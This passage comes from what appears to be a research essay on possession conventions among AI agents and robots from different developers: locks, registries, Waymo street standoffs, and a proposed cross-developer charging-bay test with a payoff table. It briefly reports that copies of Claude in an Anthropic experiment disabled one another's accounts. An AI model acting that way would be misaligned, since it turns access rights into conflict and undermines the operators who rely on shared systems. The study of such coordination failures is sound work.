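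Davidson and colleagues doubt that such standards can be enough, because nobody can define a protocol in advance for every situation that agents will meet, or enforce one on agents that belong to other parties. The first objection is weaker for possession than for collaboration in general, because a short rule such as "a valid booking beats earlier arrival, and earlier arrival decides if there is no booking" covers many cases. The second objection depends on whether a developer gains by breaking the rule. If nearly everyone else follows the standard and fights are damaging, a self-interested developer does best to follow it too, even without enforcement.

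A message standard does not supply such a rule by itself. It may let one robot report a booking and another report that it arrived first, without settling which report takes priority. Developers would have to agree separately on how to rank the cues. They could write the ranking in ordinary language, since Chirra and colleagues found that coding agents can turn written conventions for Hanabi into working programs. Hayler and colleagues' shared principles are less suitable, because agents following them would reject arbitrary conventions, and a ranking of possession cues is partly arbitrary.

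### Records outside the agents

Most of these questions don't arise if the charging bay has a lock that opens only for the robot with the booking. Robots from different developers then don't need a shared convention, because a robot without access cannot take the bay and has nothing to gain by fighting. Git worked the same way for Carlini's agents when it rejected the second claim.

Blocking changes by agents that don't hold a lock matters more than recording which agent holds it. In Cursor's first system, agents could change the shared file without holding the lock, so the lock was only a signal they could ignore. A "reserved" sign is also only a signal. It can serve as a possession cue if all the agents respect it, but it doesn't resolve a dispute between an agent that goes by signs and one that goes by who arrived first.

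Even an enforced record fails if the contestants can change it. In Anthropic's experiment with the three copies of Claude, the agents could disable one another's accounts, so access rights became another source of conflict. A third party, such as the owner of the building or the operator of a database, has to control the record. That party also needs a rule for claims that nobody uses any more. Cursor's agents sometimes failed while holding a lock, and everyone else had to wait. Making claims expire after a fixed time would solve this, provided the time is long enough for legitimate work.

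A record also has to identify what the agents are competing over. Carlini's locks worked while there were many separate tasks. When the agents began to compile Linux, a very large program, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so sixteen agents were no faster than one. Locks on task names could not divide what was effectively a single task. Carlini solved the problem by having an existing compiler handle most of the files in each test, so that different agents worked on different bugs.

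Different developers may also rely on different records. If one company's robots check the building's booking system and another's check the charging company's, each can have a valid claim to the same charger at the same hour. A shared registry solves this where there is one obvious authority, as in a warehouse or a software project, but is less likely to exist for a gap in traffic or a stretch of pavement.

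### Cars in narrow streets

Self-driving cars regularly compete for road space that no lock protects. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a video of two driverless cars from the same company, Waymo, that met in a street with room for only one. Both hesitated and repeatedly tried to edge past each other, taking far longer than human drivers would have. Hayler and colleagues' tunnel game is based on this kind of case.

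Other standoffs are harder to interpret. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* mentions a November 2024 video in which two Waymo cars were stuck behind a delivery van. A third, apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, had stopped with a fourth behind it. An expert quoted in the article says that each car acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion when they are close together. But the van was also an obstacle, so the cars' rules for giving way may not have been the main cause.

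A widely shared standoff between three Waymo cars on 6 December 2025, reported in ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), probably had little to do with possession. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo said that two of the cars had touched at low speed while turning on a dead-end street. The third car may have stopped because of the collision.

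Sharing a developer evidently does not guarantee a working rule. If two cars have the same policy and see the same situation from opposite ends, they will tend to do the same thing, so if the policy is to wait when in doubt, both will wait. They need a cue that differs between them, such as which car is nearer to a place to pull over, and both have to act on it.

All these standoffs involved cars from a single company, so they cannot show whether cars from two companies would do worse. A mixed pair might even do better. If one company's car waits five seconds before moving and the other's waits two, the car with the shorter wait goes first and the two pass without a shared convention. But the same difference could cause trouble when both cars are inclined to go.

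### A test with several developers' agents

Two studies come closest to testing whether models from different developers would share possession conventions, but each leaves out an essential part. Fabbri and colleagues tested possession with people rather than models. Hayler and colleagues paired models from different developers, but in games where no player was an owner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says more generally that current evaluations fail to measure how agents behave in groups.

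In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had models compete for a scarce resource. In each round, three or four agents each decided whether to request one unit from a supply of one or two. The agents used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and could not communicate. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and total requests did not exceed the supply, or if it made no request and total requests did exceed the supply. Otherwise it lost a point.

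Too many agents asked in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones, although Mori and Johnson say other differences between the runs may have affected this comparison. Agents that asked at random, with a probability matched to the supply, would have exceeded the supply much less often. With three agents and one unit, each would ask with probability 1/3, and two or more would ask in 25.9% of rounds.

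No agent in this game starts as the owner, but the agents could have established one. Each saw how many agents had asked in recent rounds and how its own choices had turned out. Once one agent had asked alone, it could have kept asking while the others stayed away. The others would lose a point each round whether they stayed away or asked, so no agent could do better by breaking this arrangement alone. The high overload rates suggest that the agents generally did not find this solution. The prompts may be part of the reason, since some agents were given personalities such as "contrarian" and none were told that the other players were language models.

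A direct test would use the charging bay, with models from at least three developers. Each developer would supply several independently written programs or model versions, so that the within-developer score does not come only from pairing identical copies. Two agents at a time would decide, without talking, whether to claim the bay or yield, and each pair would swap roles. The payoffs could be the same as before, with 4 for the hour and −10 for a lost fight.

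The descriptions would call the agents "unit K" and "unit T" and avoid words such as "owner" and "steal". The order of the agents and cues would also be shuffled, because language models often rely on word order to coordinate. A second set of games would use the word "owner". If the models agreed much more often in those games, their shared rule would be more about the word than about the situation.

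The researchers would then vary whether the two cues favor the same agent. The agent that arrived first would also have the booking in some contests, but not in others. The table shows the average payoffs that agents from two developers would get under different combinations of rules, if each developer's agents all follow one rule.

| How the two developers' rules compare | Within each developer | Between developers, cues agree | Between developers, cues conflict |
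|---|---|---|---|
| Both respect owners and use the same cue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both respect owners but use different cues | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| One respects owners, the other follows the mirror convention, same cue | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| One respects owners, the other follows the mirror convention, different cues | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Neither uses a cue, and all fight 40% of the time | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The fourth row looks odd but follows from the rules. Suppose agent A thinks that whoever arrived first should keep possession, and agent B thinks that whoever has the booking should give way. If A arrived first and B has the booking, A fights and B yields, so their differences over which fact matters and whom it favors cancel out.

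Developers who tested only their own agents would see a score of 2 in each of the first four rows and could not tell those rows apart. The evidence on common text suggests the second row, where agents from different developers coordinate until arrival and booking point to different agents. Further games could add a registry that only displays a name, then one that refuses the second claim. Comparing the two would show how much of the improvement comes from the record and how much from its enforcement.

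The test needs enough conflicting contests to measure agreement with some precision. The threshold calculated earlier for these payoffs is 68% agreement on who the owner is. If the models agreed in 80 of 100 independent contests, the standard error would be 4 percentage points, small enough to conclude with reasonable confidence that their rate of agreement is above the threshold. Asking the same models the same question 100 times would not provide 100 independent contests, so the researchers would also have to vary the setting, using charging bays, software tasks and narrow streets, for example.
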